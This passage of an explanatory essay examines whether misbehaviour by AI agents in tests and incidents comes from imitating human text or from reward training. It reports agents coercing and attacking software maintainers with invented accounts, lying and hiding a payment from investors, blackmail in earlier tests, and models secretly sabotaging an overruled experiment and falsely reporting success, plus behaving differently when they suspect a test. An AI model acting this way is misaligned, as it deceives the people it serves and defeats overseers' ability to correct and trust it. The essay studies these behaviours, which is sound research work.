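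But a goal doesn't give a model the idea of inventing people to win an argument. People have long done this online, and a model could easily have read about it. Reward may have selected a tactic the model had already learned in pre-training, as with the manipulation that chatbots learned from simulated users' ratings.

The model's excuses are also hard to classify. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the test in simulation. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people.

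People rationalise too, so the model may have learned to do it from them. Or the habit could come from reinforcement learning, where most of a model's targets may well have been simulated, and assuming so would usually have been right. Järviniemi and colleagues found similar behaviour, though less of it, in models from other companies. A quirk in Anthropic's data is therefore a less likely cause, but the finding doesn't show whether the behaviour came from human text or from reward, because the other companies also train on human text and then for reward.

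The Institute's simulation could help separate these explanations. If developers ran it on copies of a model saved before and after training on hacking tasks, they could see whether that training made the attacks more frequent. They could also change the task so that the maintainer's approval no longer helped the model reach its goal. A model pursuing that goal should then leave him alone, while one playing an aggrieved or domineering character might keep attacking him.

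An earlier incident shows why the second test would be useful. An autonomous agent published a personal attack on a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a widely used plotting library, after he rejected its code. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes this as an attempt to coerce him into reversing his decision. The attack served the agent's goal, but it also resembled what an offended person might do in one of the many internet quarrels in the training text, so the behaviour alone doesn't reveal the cause.

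### Lies in simulated businesses

In a simulated business, the score is money, and the unpaid refund and fabricated supplier bids in the vending-machine tests each saved or earned some. Price-fixing would be just as hard to trace to a single cause, because agreeing prices with a rival raises an agent's profit and the training text also contains many discussions of cartels.

Researchers could learn more by changing the instructions and the model separately. They could ask the same model to run a shop that customers would recommend, rather than to maximise its bank balance. If the lies disappeared, the blunt instruction probably caused them. They could also give the original instruction to a version trained without reinforcement learning. If that version lied as often, despite being a less capable trader, the lying probably came from imitation.

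Sometimes a model deceives people because its user wants it to. Lynch and colleagues placed GPT-5.5 on the laptop of a fictional founder who was closing his company. At his request, it sent investors a payout figure that the company's lawyer had not approved. It then wrote a suspicious investor a reply that left out a $35,000 payment to the founder, and it removed that payment from the accounts. It refused only when he asked it to rewrite the minutes of a board meeting.

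The model had nothing to gain here and was not facing shutdown. An obliging employee might do the same, and so might a model rewarded in training for satisfying users. In another run of the same scenario, GPT-5.5 discovered the payment, ignored the founder's order to stop and warned the investors without his knowledge. The same model can therefore fail by obeying too readily or by acting on its own, which makes it hard to attribute either response to a fixed character.

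### What newer models do

Blackmail has almost vanished from the original tests, at least in Anthropic's models. The Jerusalem Post reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has scored perfectly on them. Haiku 4.5 was trained on similar dilemmas and Opus 4.5 was not, so Opus 4.5's score is stronger evidence. The scenario may also have been in later models' training data, since Anthropic published it in 2025. Kutasov and colleagues avoided this problem by using models whose pre-training had finished before it was published.

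Lynch and colleagues looked for new failures instead. In one scenario, a model works as a research agent at an AI company and has objected to an experiment that would remove another model's internal representations of introspection. The project leader overrules it. Over 20 runs for each of 12 models, the researchers counted how often the model interfered anyway. These are some of the results:

| Model | Interfered secretly | Interfered but told the team |
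|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11 | 8 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 1 | 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 | 13 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0 | 7 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 5 |
| Grok 4.3 | 0 | 3 |

In one run, Gemini replaced a file so that the experiment would do nothing, then reported success. It admitted the change only when the project leader asked specific questions. Training for reward would not obviously teach a model to ruin the work it was asked to do, so this looks more like the behavior of an inherited character, perhaps a conscientious objector or a fictional AI that protects its own kind. But the researchers had written much of that character by giving the model a history of objections to read. They had also adjusted the scenario while testing it on Gemini 3.1 Pro and one of the Claude models, so the table isn't a fair ranking.

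Any improvement is hard to interpret if models can recognise a test. In the 2025 study, Claude blackmailed in 55.1 per cent of runs in which it concluded that the situation was real, and in 6.5 per cent of runs in which it concluded that it was being tested. The researchers sorted the runs by what the model wrote and didn't control what it believed, so the difference may have another cause. Suspecting a test also doesn't always make a model behave better. In Lynch and colleagues' experiment, Gemini 3.1 Pro suspected a test in 12 of its 20 runs, and it secretly sabotaged the work in 7 of those 12 and in 4 of the other 8.

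The same doubt applies to the hacking incident. Constantin reports that newer Claude models began the attack far less often when Anthropic replayed the scenario. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the Institute disagree about whether the newer models improved because of better training or because they were more aware of being tested.
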